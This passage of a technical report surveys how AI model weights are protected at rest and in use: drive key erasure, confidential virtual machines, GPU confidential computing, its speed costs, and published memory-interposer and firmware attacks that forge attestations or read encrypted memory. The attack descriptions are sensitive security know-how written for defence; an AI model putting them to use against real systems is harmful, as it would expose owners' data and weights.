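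That claim is fair for the hard key, because the block determines that key's state directly from information that start-up code supplies before any firmware loads. It is weaker for the soft key, because drive firmware reports that key's state and the block only signs the report. A provider that does not trust the firmware should accept only a hard erase as proof.

### Weights that need two organisations' consent

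The optional party keys could make stored weights readable only when two organisations agree. This is an application drawn from the design, not a reported use. For example, a developer might store its weights on a partner's drives under an agreement that neither will load the model alone. The developer would hold the owner's key, and the partner would hold an access key in its own key service:

1. When the developer creates the encrypted range, it makes the media key depend on both the owner's key and a new party key that only the partner can open.
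2. Each time the drive powers up, the developer asks the partner for access. The partner checks the drive's certificate and sends its access key in encrypted form, so the developer's server can pass it on but can't read it.
3. The drive combines both keys and unlocks the range. If either organisation refuses, the drive can't calculate the media secret.

L.O.C.K. includes a command that lets the partner test whether its access key opens the right party key, and another that replaces the access key without rewriting the data. Neither command confirms that the media key depends on the party key. The drive's firmware must mix in the party keys, and L.O.C.K. also allows media keys that depend on none, for compatibility with older software. Malicious firmware could therefore leave out the partner's key when it creates the range. The partner would need assurance about the firmware running at the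 time, which attestation could provide.

The partner also consents only to unlocking the range, not to each later use of the weights. Once the range is open, the server can read and copy all the weights, and the partner cannot refuse until the next time the drive starts. The partner would therefore need some control over what the server does with the data. Losing the partner's access key would make the weights on that drive permanently unreadable, so both organisations should keep secure backups of their keys.

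### What L.O.C.K. leaves to the drive maker

OCP describes L.O.C.K. as a firm commitment for storage products that Google and Microsoft will use, but the specification lists no shipped drive that includes it. When OCP released version 1.0 in September 2025, the firmware for the key management block did not yet exist. A provider that advertises L.O.C.K. should be able to name the drive model and firmware version, and show the independent review that OCP expects each product to undergo.

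The threat model is ambitious. It covers states that intercept a drive on its way to the data centre, steal it, open its chips, or run their own firmware on it with the manufacturer's stolen signing key. But the asset it protects is data at rest, and several tasks remain outside the specification:

- Drive firmware has to enforce the 281 TB limit for each media key.
- Drive firmware also decides who may erase or replace keys. An attacker who gets that permission could destroy the weights instead of stealing them, so the owner needs a backup on separate equipment.
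- Nothing in the design prevents someone with physical access from making the drive unusable.
- Manufacturers design their own encryption engines, so a mistake there could still expose data.
- A drive that must meet one particular Common Criteria requirement, part of an international scheme for certifying security products, may be unable to offer Key Per I/O. L.O.C.K. mixes each key it receives with a secret inside the drive so that the drive can later erase the data, and the requirement doesn't currently allow that.

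### Overwriting, shredding or destroying the keys

A provider has three realistic ways to remove the weights from an old drive. The times below assume a 30 TB drive that writes 5 GB per second.

| | Overwriting | Shredding | Attested cryptographic erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it destroys | Data at every address the server can reach | The drive | The keys |
| Time | 100 minutes | Minutes, after transport to the shredder | Little more than a restart |
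| Evidence | Reading the drive afterwards | A witness, or a record of serial numbers | A signed statement from the drive |
| Main weakness | Flash may keep old copies at places the server can't reach | Someone may steal or swap the drive first | A design fault, or a key copied earlier |
| Reuse of the drive | Yes | No | Yes |

Overwriting is the weakest choice for flash drives, for the same reason that old key records survived on the Samsung and Sandisk models. Shredding doesn't require trusting the drive's designers, but it produces a lot of electronic waste, which OCP lists as something L.O.C.K. aims to reduce. It also depends on staff looking after every drive until it reaches the shredder. Providers will always need to shred some drives, because a broken drive that can't start can't erase its keys or sign a statement.

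For the most valuable weights, a provider can erase the keys while the drive is still in its rack and then shred the drive. Erasing the keys protects the weights while the drive is taken to the shredder, and shredding protects them if the erase was faulty. For ordinary customer data, an attested hard erase on a well-reviewed drive seems sufficient and would let the provider reuse or sell the drive.

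A company that rents storage has no physical access to the drives, and its checkpoint is probably on several of them and in backups, so erasing one drive leaves other copies intact. If the company encrypted the checkpoint itself, it can make all the copies unreadable at once by destroying the key. But a wrapped copy of the data key is usually stored beside each copy of the checkpoint, and anyone who can use the wrapping key can still unwrap it. The company therefore has to destroy the wrapping key in its HSM, which also makes every other checkpoint under that key unreadable. For this reason, it should use a separate wrapping key for each group of checkpoints that it expects to delete together. Even then, the erase fails if a server that once loaded the model has kept the data key or the unencrypted weights.

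## Protecting weights while accelerators use them

Weights that are encrypted on every drive and cable must still be readable inside the server while the model runs. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes them as impractical for real workloads because of their overhead. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider's hypervisor can read all of main memory, and so can an intruder who takes it over.

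Providers offer two kinds of protection. One encrypts the memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. The other leaves the provider in control of the machine but removes its staff's means of viewing the data inside.

### Encrypting memory to shut out the host

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are server processor features that create confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The hypervisor can still start and stop the machine, but can read its memory only as ciphertext.

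Even if memory is encrypted, a malicious hypervisor could restore an old page or swap one page for another. TDX detects such tampering. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over AMD's older SEV because of the same risk. When the virtual machine starts, the processor also signs a measurement of the loaded software.

At its best, this approach protects the owner even from a dishonest provider. A rogue administrator, an intruder in the hypervisor and a company acting on a government's orders would all have to defeat the processor's protections, which researchers with physical access to the memory have done. The owner still has to trust AMD or Intel, the maker of the accelerator, and all the software inside the virtual machine, including its operating system.

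In practice, the owner may still have to trust the cloud provider. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a chat service intended to let users avoid trusting the cloud company. They ran it in Azure on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an AMD processor, but acknowledged that the demonstration still required trust in Azure because the confidential machine included closed-source code. An owner should ask who wrote each piece of code in the measurement and whether outsiders can inspect it.

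### Removing the operators' access

In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff manage the hosts through a set of commands that AWS authenticates and logs. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and, by Wilson's account, affirmed all of AWS's claims. AWS has since added a mathematical proof that virtual machines are isolated from one another.

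Nitro Enclaves, which AWS introduced in 2020, isolate part of a customer's virtual machine. They can protect data from the customer's own administrators as well as from AWS. An enclave has no permanent storage or remote login, and it can prove what code it is running before AWS's key service gives it a key. This suits small programs that handle keys. A large model also needs accelerators, and for AI work Wilson points to attestation of a whole virtual machine, a feature AWS added in 2025.

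The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't depend on the features of a particular accelerator. AWS can put any chip behind the same barrier without waiting for its manufacturer to build a TEE, and the customer avoids the overhead of encrypting traffic between the processor and the accelerator. But the customer has to trust AWS completely, because AWS designs the cards, writes the hypervisor and supplies the attestation. Removing staff logins doesn't stop someone from taking a memory module, so the customer should check separately that the machine type encrypts its memory.

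AWS's design seems sufficient for an owner whose main worry is a rogue employee or another tenant. An owner who also worries that the provider itself might steal the weights needs encrypted memory, with attestation from a chip maker that the provider doesn't control.

### From the processor to the accelerator

A confidential virtual machine protects only main memory, and by default no other device can read that memory, including the GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was its first to support confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the weights reach the GPU:

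1. The provider assigns a whole GPU to the confidential virtual machine. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU's firmware.
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation. Programs can't run on the GPU until this check succeeds.
4. The driver encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that the rest of the system can read.
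5. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its tag and decrypts it into protected memory.

The two ends count messages separately and use the count as the nonce, so the GPU rejects a recorded message if an attacker sends it again. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's debug port, restricts the BMC to basic health information, and turns off the performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, and an owner should refuse to release keys to a GPU in that mode.

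Published descriptions disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for GPU memory in one passage, but in another they describe the GPU decrypting data as it enters the protected area. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise for a particular GPU model, an owner should assume that only access controls and the chip's packaging protect the weights in that memory.

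The bounce buffer is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second into one of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. Adding processor threads didn't help because each GPU's encrypted session uses a single core, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. Another of their tests reached 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. If eight GPUs load a 1 TB model in parallel, each receives 125 GB, which would take between 13 and 36 seconds instead of about two and a half. The delay is tolerable when loading a model, since the weights then stay in the GPUs, but confidential mode is a poor fit for programs that keep moving weights in and out.

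Two newer standards remove the bounce buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic on the PCIe link in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and then admit it to the trusted area, so the device can read the machine's private memory directly. The GPU and processor must support both standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, has the necessary hardware. In June 2026, however, Asad and Grunseid reported that TDISP was not yet shipping on their combination of Blackwell GPUs and Intel processors. A provider that lists TDISP as a feature should be able to show that the machine it offers uses it.

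### Links between accelerators

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can have eight GPUs, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. This is for performance, according to an automatically generated summary on NVIDIA's announcement of this mode. Blackwell encrypts NVLink among up to eight GPUs.

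The hardware had this ability before customers could use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper described the eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but that month NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed the B200 only as a single GPU with a bounce buffer. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running eight GPUs together.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From processor to GPU | Bounce buffer | Bounce buffer, or IDE and TDISP with a compatible processor and software | NVLink-C2C, a direct link between chips |
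| GPUs in one confidential system | One or eight | Up to eight | A whole rack, according to NVIDIA |
| Encryption between GPUs | No | Yes | Yes, according to NVIDIA |

The Rubin column is based on the product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, where NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" across its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack of 72 GPUs. Vera is NVIDIA's own processor, so a customer would depend on one chip maker instead of two. None of the measurements below covers Rubin.

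It is less clear how well the cloud providers' own accelerators protect weights. Wilson claims that AWS enforces confidentiality across "AI accelerators by design", but doesn't name Trainium. The claim is about the Nitro barrier around the chip, not encryption inside it. Google has described firmware checks and proprietary network encryption, but a customer can't tell from these whether Google's staff could read the weights in a TPU's memory. Someone renting either chip should ask whether the accelerator produces its own attestation, whether the host can read its memory, and whether the links between chips are encrypted.

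### The cost in speed

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at up to 98% of normal speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports the tests behind this claim, which ran the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 on B300 GPUs. Across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. Only two combinations lost 2% or less, so the average of about 96% of normal speed would be a fairer figure to advertise.

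Outside measurements vary much more. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may not be neutral, but they published unfavourable results along with favourable ones. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single GPU for Mozilla on Google Cloud. Their headline losses of 17.7% and 21.1% are relative to the slower, confidential speed, but the table gives them as a share of normal speed.

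| Test | GPUs | Model size (parameters) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229 billion | About 3% |
| | Four B200s | 229 billion | 1.5% |
| | One B200, standard software | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| | One B200, patched software | 72 billion | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 15.0% |
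| | One H100 | 30 billion | 17.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 3 billion | 22% |
| | One H100 | 32 billion | 0.3% |

Much of the variation comes from the commands that the processor sends to start each small program on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In one of their tests, the model needed about 185 commands to produce the next token (a word or part of a word) for eight requests at once. The extra 12 microseconds per command add 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. In confidential mode, the measured step took 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third.

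Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands and sending it as one. In an artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Confidential mode also causes a delay when the GPU returns each token to the processor, because the GPU can't start the next step during the copy as it normally would. A patch that hands the copying to a separate worker cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without confidential mode.

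NVIDIA lists this patch among its optimisations, but Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that it was not yet standard in common model-serving programs. A customer who installs one of those programs unmodified could therefore lose a third of their throughput on the same hardware that NVIDIA advertises at 98%.

A fixed delay per command matters less when the GPU has more arithmetic to do between commands, which would explain why Biderman and colleagues found almost no performance loss with their largest model. Wang and colleagues found a greater loss with their 30-billion-parameter model than with their 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it probably gives the GPU less work per command. That could explain the greater loss, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the cause.

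The evidence on how batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together, affects overhead is contradictory. Asad and Grunseid expect larger batches to spread the fixed delay over more work. Biderman and colleagues found that the overhead rose significantly at 32 requests and above. The tests used different hardware and software, so a customer should measure the overhead on its own model at the load it expects.

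Delays at busy times can also be much worse than the average loss suggests. With 32 simultaneous requests, the median wait for the first token from Wang and colleagues' larger model was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because the confidential server had already reached its limit. They suggest starting with 15–25% extra capacity.

With several GPUs, the slowdown also depends on how much encrypted data they exchange, which is greatest while the model reads the prompt. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid's 229-billion-parameter model lost 14.4% of its throughput for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the typical loss and kept 94% of the throughput, so spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs is wasteful in confidential mode.

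In confidential mode, engineers also lose their usual tools for timing code on the GPU, and NVIDIA's operations guide warns that some features of CUDA, the company's programming system, aren't supported. Power use doesn't rise, and the GPU reserves only 700 megabytes of its memory.

### Training

Confidential mode slows training more than inference because GPUs exchange data constantly during training. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s. Confidential mode made each step 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters, and 11% longer for one with about 43 billion that uses only some of them at a time. At those rates, a 90-day run would take 100 to 102 days. The slowdown for the first model rose to 24% when they trained it with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

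They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs. They put the loss of NVLink speed in the two group operations they tested at about 10%, but their own figures give losses of 13% and 16%, the latter a fall from 185 to 156 GB per second. Small messages slowed more, taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

These tests all ran inside one server, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data going to another server must pass through the processor and the bounce buffer at each end. At 10 GB per second, that route could use only a fifth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit network link. TDISP should allow direct transfers once GPUs and network cards both support it. The 10–13% figure cannot be used to estimate the overhead of training a frontier model confidentially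 until someone measures training across many servers.

### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, is turning RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for the accelerator to protect the weights even if the attacker controls the server around it.

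| Requirement | What it means | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust | An identity built in at the factory, key storage that the host can't read, and attestation | Largely present |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator decides what the host can read, and the host can't override it | Depends on the processor's TEE |
| Encrypted links | Hardware encryption of all traffic between accelerators | Present for up to eight GPUs |
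| Tamper protection | Defences around the computing cores and any memory that holds readable data | Covers only basic physical attacks |
| Code verification | Signature checks on every program the accelerator runs, not just its firmware | Depends on the processor's TEE for programs beyond the firmware |

Current hardware comes closest to meeting the first requirement. NVIDIA added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot with Hopper, and its GPUs sign their attestations with a key fused into the chip. The draft goes a little further by requiring accelerators to authenticate each other without relying on the host.

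Thiergart and colleagues' main criticism is that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine holds the session key and handles the weights in plaintext before encrypting them for the GPU. An attacker who breaks SEV-SNP or TDX can take the weights from main memory or send the GPU commands as if they were the owner. Better protection inside the GPU wouldn't prevent either attack, so the criticism seems right. It also applies to Hopper.

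They also object that commercial designs leave physical attacks out of scope, but this is slightly too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against basic physical attacks, such as a device that records PCIe traffic, and exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". But a state with $1 billion to spend would use sophisticated attacks, so Blackwell still falls well short of SL5.

Checking each program's signature would not be enough to verify code, because an attacker might combine permitted operations in a harmful order. For example, copying data and returning an answer are both legitimate, but a compromised host could have the accelerator copy some of the weights into the answer. The draft calls this a composition attack and notes that current products have no defence against it.

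### Ascend-CC, an accelerator that doesn't trust its host

Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC as a promising alternative. Dhar and colleagues, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, built this prototype by modifying the firmware and software of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. It needs no TEE on the processor, because the host never handles readable weights:

1. The model's owner agrees on a secret key directly with the accelerator, after checking its identity and firmware. The user who will send prompts agrees on a separate key.
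2. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs that will process them. It also creates an authentication code that covers the programs in their correct order.
3. The host copies the encrypted model and prompt into the accelerator's memory, along with a list of tasks to run.
4. When the host gives the command to start, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to that memory and to the task list.
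5. The accelerator checks that the tasks point to the right programs in the right order. It stops if anything has changed.
6. It decrypts the weights and runs the model.
7. It encrypts the answer with the user's key and only then lets the host read it. It erases the old prompt before accepting another.

The accelerator must remove the host's access before decrypting the weights, because otherwise the host could copy them between the two steps. The check in step 5 stops a host from adding a task that copies weights into the answer, because the task list would no longer match what the owner and user approved.

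The prototype generally added less than 0.1% to the response time of Llama versions with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The overhead reached 16% for a model with only 125 million parameters and a prompt of 50 tokens, because the computation was so short. Dhar and colleagues processed one request at a time and expect larger batches to increase the overhead slightly.

Their results don't show that the design would work for a frontier model. A 13-billion-parameter model with a long prompt exhausted the accelerator's 32 GB of memory, and they didn't test encrypted links between several accelerators. Their security analysis is informal and leaves out side channels. The prototype also doesn't meet the draft's requirement for tamper protection. They argue that a provider with physical access can't steal the data because everything entering and leaving the accelerator is encrypted, but that doesn't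 cover someone who opens the package and reads the decrypted weights inside. The owner still has to trust Huawei, which makes the chip and signs its firmware.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest another defence against composition attacks that doesn't need the chip maker's help. An owner could combine many operations into a few large programs, verify that these can't leak data alone or in sequence, and allow nothing else to run. This would take considerable engineering and would not protect against physical tampering. The other missing features have to come from the chip makers. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it advises them to approach manufacturers while new accelerators are still being designed, because security hardware takes years to develop.

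## Physical attacks on encrypted memory, and the replies

The encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine is stored on removable modules, and the ciphertext travels between them and the processor along exposed wires. Since 2024, researchers have defeated this protection on AMD and Intel servers with equipment costing between $10 and $1,000. Most of the attacks use an interposer, here a device that fits between a memory module and its slot.

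### Two shortcuts in memory encryption

Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, the mode most disk encryption uses, or with a close variant. Writing the same data to the same address therefore produces the same ciphertext each time, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*. This matters more in memory than on a stolen disk, because a program may write to one address millions of times while an attacker watches.

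The toy disk cipher from earlier, which adds a mask, multiplies by 5 and subtracts the mask, shows what the attacker can learn. Suppose a program writes the bits of a secret key to the same address, one after another:

| Secret bit | Ciphertext if the mask is always 10 | Ciphertext if the mask is 10, 20, 30, 40, then 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 45 | 85 |
| 1 | 45 | 24 |
| 0 | 40 | 59 |
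| 1 | 45 | 3 |

If the mask is fixed, only two values ever appear on the wires, so the key must be 01101 or 10010, and an attacker who knows a single bit can tell which. Changing the mask stops the values on the wires from repeating.

This method works poorly on the weights. A 16-byte block might hold eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list, and the weights don't change while the model runs. Keys are a better target because cryptographic programs often process them in small pieces. A thief can use a stolen key to get the weights.

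The second shortcut is that the processor doesn't check freshness, meaning whether memory has returned the latest data. An attacker can therefore put old ciphertext back unnoticed, as on a disk. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, lists this kind of replay among four hypervisor attacks that encryption alone doesn't stop. The others are swapping pages, making two addresses lead to the same page, and filling a page with random bytes. SEV-SNP prevents these attacks with a table of who owns each page, which the processor checks before it lets software write to that page. The table doesn't stop an attacker who tampers with the wires between the processor and the memory.

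Intel's SGX technology, which isolates part of a program, originally changed the encryption on every write and detected replays. Intel later dropped both protections, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attribute this to a wish to raise the amount of memory SGX could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. If every 64-byte piece of memory had its own 8-byte counter, 1 TB would need about 125 GB of counters. These wouldn't fit inside the processor, so they would have to be kept in memory too, where an attacker could replay them. The processor would then need further counters to check the first ones, and a single read could require several more reads.

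### Five attacks in two years

The first of these attacks, BadRAM, appeared in 2024. Researchers altered the configuration chip on a memory module so that the processor treated two addresses as separate although they led to the same memory. Heise online's *BadRAM* describes the chip as technology some 30 years old that is often badly secured. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory configuration at start-up, according to CyberInsider.

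A year later, Battering RAM bypassed that check. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects addresses when the attacker flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap and TEE.fail instead record memory traffic and exploit repeated ciphertext. DDRop, the newest attack, drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data.

DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

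| Attack | Product attacked | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | Configuration chip on a memory module | About $10 | Replay of old memory contents; false attestation | Firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Interposer and control of the host's software | About $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; corruption or replay of AMD memory | Outside the threat model |
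| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Interposer and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Interposer and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Outside the threat model |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | One brief visit to fit an interposer, and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Contents of a TDX virtual machine; false TDX attestation; less on AMD | Outside the threat model |

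The prices for BadRAM and Battering RAM come from SecurityWeek, as does the price for WireTap, in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The $159 price that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) give in *DDRop* excludes labour and development, but they have published the design, so the next attacker can skip most of the development.

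The attacks use cheap equipment but are still not easy to carry out in a data centre. TEE.fail could monitor only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, so Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. The provider, as a company, has both physical access and control of the software, but a technician who can only open a server would need an accomplice or a separate break-in.

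DDRop's most direct results were on TDX, where De Meulemeester and colleagues corrupted the setting that stops the hypervisor from debugging a customer's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor could then copy the machine's readable memory, and the researchers restored the original setting so that the customer's attestation looked unchanged. An attacker who did this while a server was loading a model could take the weights as they passed through main memory on their way to the GPU.

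None of the five attacks reads weights from the GPU's own memory. In data-centre models, that memory is inside the chip package, so there is no slot for an interposer.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one leaked secret

A thief with a stolen attestation key can vouch for insecure machines, and every owner who trusts that key may send secrets to those machines. This can expose far more than a stolen data key, which exposes one checkpoint.

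On Intel servers, SGX and TDX attestations depend on a key that Intel certifies for each machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server with a fully up-to-date security status by watching the server produce a single signature. They could then sign an attestation for any code on any computer, including one with no TEE. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said the same of the SGX key they extracted.

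Suppose an owner's key service releases a data key only to a confidential virtual machine running approved software. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to sign a report containing the approved measurements. If the thief also has credentials for the key service, the service will send the data key to the thief's unprotected machine. The thief needs no physical access to the server that runs the model. The HSM will have worked correctly, and the log will show a valid attestation.

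Intel's attestation key is exposed because it passes through main memory. On AMD, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program inside the virtual machine. This is serious for the customer running that machine, but it doesn't let anyone impersonate AMD hardware.

DDRop produces false attestations without stealing a key. The attacker starts their own virtual machine on the tampered server and overwrites the machine's recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's genuine software then signs the false record. Revoking stolen keys wouldn't stop this attack, because the server still has its own key.

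### What TEE.fail showed about NVIDIA's attestation

Chuang and colleagues tested NVIDIA's confidential computing through dstack, a tool for running applications under TDX. They forged the Intel attestation, then presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. An application for running code notebooks and another for chatting with a language model both passed NVIDIA's check while running without TEE protection.

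The GPU attestation was genuine, but it didn't prove that the GPU was in the machine presenting it. The customer was relying on the processor's attestation for that. The result therefore supports the criticism by Thiergart and colleagues that NVIDIA's protection depends on the processor's TEE. The researchers did not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, reading its memory or forging NVIDIA's signature.

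A borrowed attestation would be much less useful against a design like Ascend-CC, where the owner of the weights agrees on a key directly with the accelerator. The weights would be encrypted for the accelerator that produced the attestation, so the thief's computer couldn't read them.

### Flaws that need no physical access

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the fault. An internal network called Infinity Fabric carries memory traffic between the parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard's firmware sets up the network's routes at each start and is supposed to lock them, but malicious firmware can skip the lock and then divert the writes that set up SEV-SNP's table of page owners. The table stays blank,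 yet the processor reports that SEV-SNP has started correctly.

The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. The attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. The researchers reported it to AMD in August 2025, and AMD has issued firmware updates, including for the two previous generations. An owner can benefit from such a fix by refusing to release keys to a machine whose attestation shows older firmware.

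Even after the repair, that internal network remained open to attack. In September 2026, about five months after Fabricked, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack, which sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. It too lets the host read a customer's memory or forge attestations. AMD had also needed microcode updates, which change how a processor carries out instructions, for a separate flaw called StackWarp. StackWarp let a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

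*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that extracts the seed of their attestation keys. The seed is in the chip's fuses, so new firmware can't replace it. AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version, and an attacker with the seed could calculate the key for a version that the machine isn't running. A rule requiring current firmware would accept an attestation signed with the current version's key. It seems safer to keep valuable weights off Milan machines altogether.

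### What the vendors exclude

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report of attacks by someone with access to the motherboard. Intel also treated such attacks as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), and both companies repeated their positions in response to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

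AMD's exclusion was at least in place beforehand, since it refers to a technical paper from 2020. But De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building and employs the technicians. I find no good answer to that objection in the vendors' statements.

The exclusion of physical attacks is acceptable in a large provider's own data centre if the main worry is a hacked hypervisor or a remote administrator, since neither can install an interposer. When an untrusted owner holds the hardware, the exclusion removes the main reason for using a TEE. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, which uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the server operators. A dishonest operator could extract secrets undetected and profit by trading ahead of users.

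### Guards and locked halls

If a processor doesn't resist physical attacks, its safety depends on the data centre's physical security. A large provider's data centre offers real protection, because an attacker must find the right server among thousands, open it and control its software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways past this protection: a dishonest technician or contractor, tampering before delivery, and a government order to give access.

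Fitting the DDRop interposer takes minutes. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which gave the provider a chance of noticing them, but DDRop runs at full speed. The provider can still look for signs of the installation, since someone has to switch the server off and open it. It could compare every unexplained shutdown with its repair records and require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server that handles valuable weights. Neither precaution would catch an interposer fitted before delivery, so new servers need an inspection too.

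Guards are no help against an untrusted owner, who employs them.

### Adding a freshness check

A processor that changed the encryption on every write and checked for old data would stop both families of attack. Current chips can't gain this through an update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

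Intel offers a stronger setting for TDX, called cryptographic integrity mode (Intel, 2026). It blocks DDRop's attack on another customer's debug setting because it detects data written under the wrong key. It doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, because they write that data under the right key. An owner should ask for this mode but can't treat it as a freshness check.

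*SecDDR* (2022), a research design, would authenticate the connection between the processor and the memory. Each time the server starts, the processor and the memory modules would agree on a new secret key, and each module would prove its identity with a certificate. Memory makers would have to build security circuits into their modules, and customers would have to trust them. Authentication wouldn't hide repeated ciphertext from an attacker who only watches the connection, so the encryption would have to change too.

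A freshness check would make an interposer far less useful to a dishonest technician in a provider's data centre. It is also the only one of these replies that would better protect a machine held by an untrusted owner, but that owner has unlimited time with the hardware and could try opening the processor package instead.

### Tying attestation to a known machine

Until better processors arrive, a customer can refuse to send secrets to a machine unless a trusted organisation vouches for it. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide that assurance. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research in which a client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one, because the check covers the server's software and not its location. The researchers tried seven ways of linking an attestation to a connection,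 and none prevented the attack.

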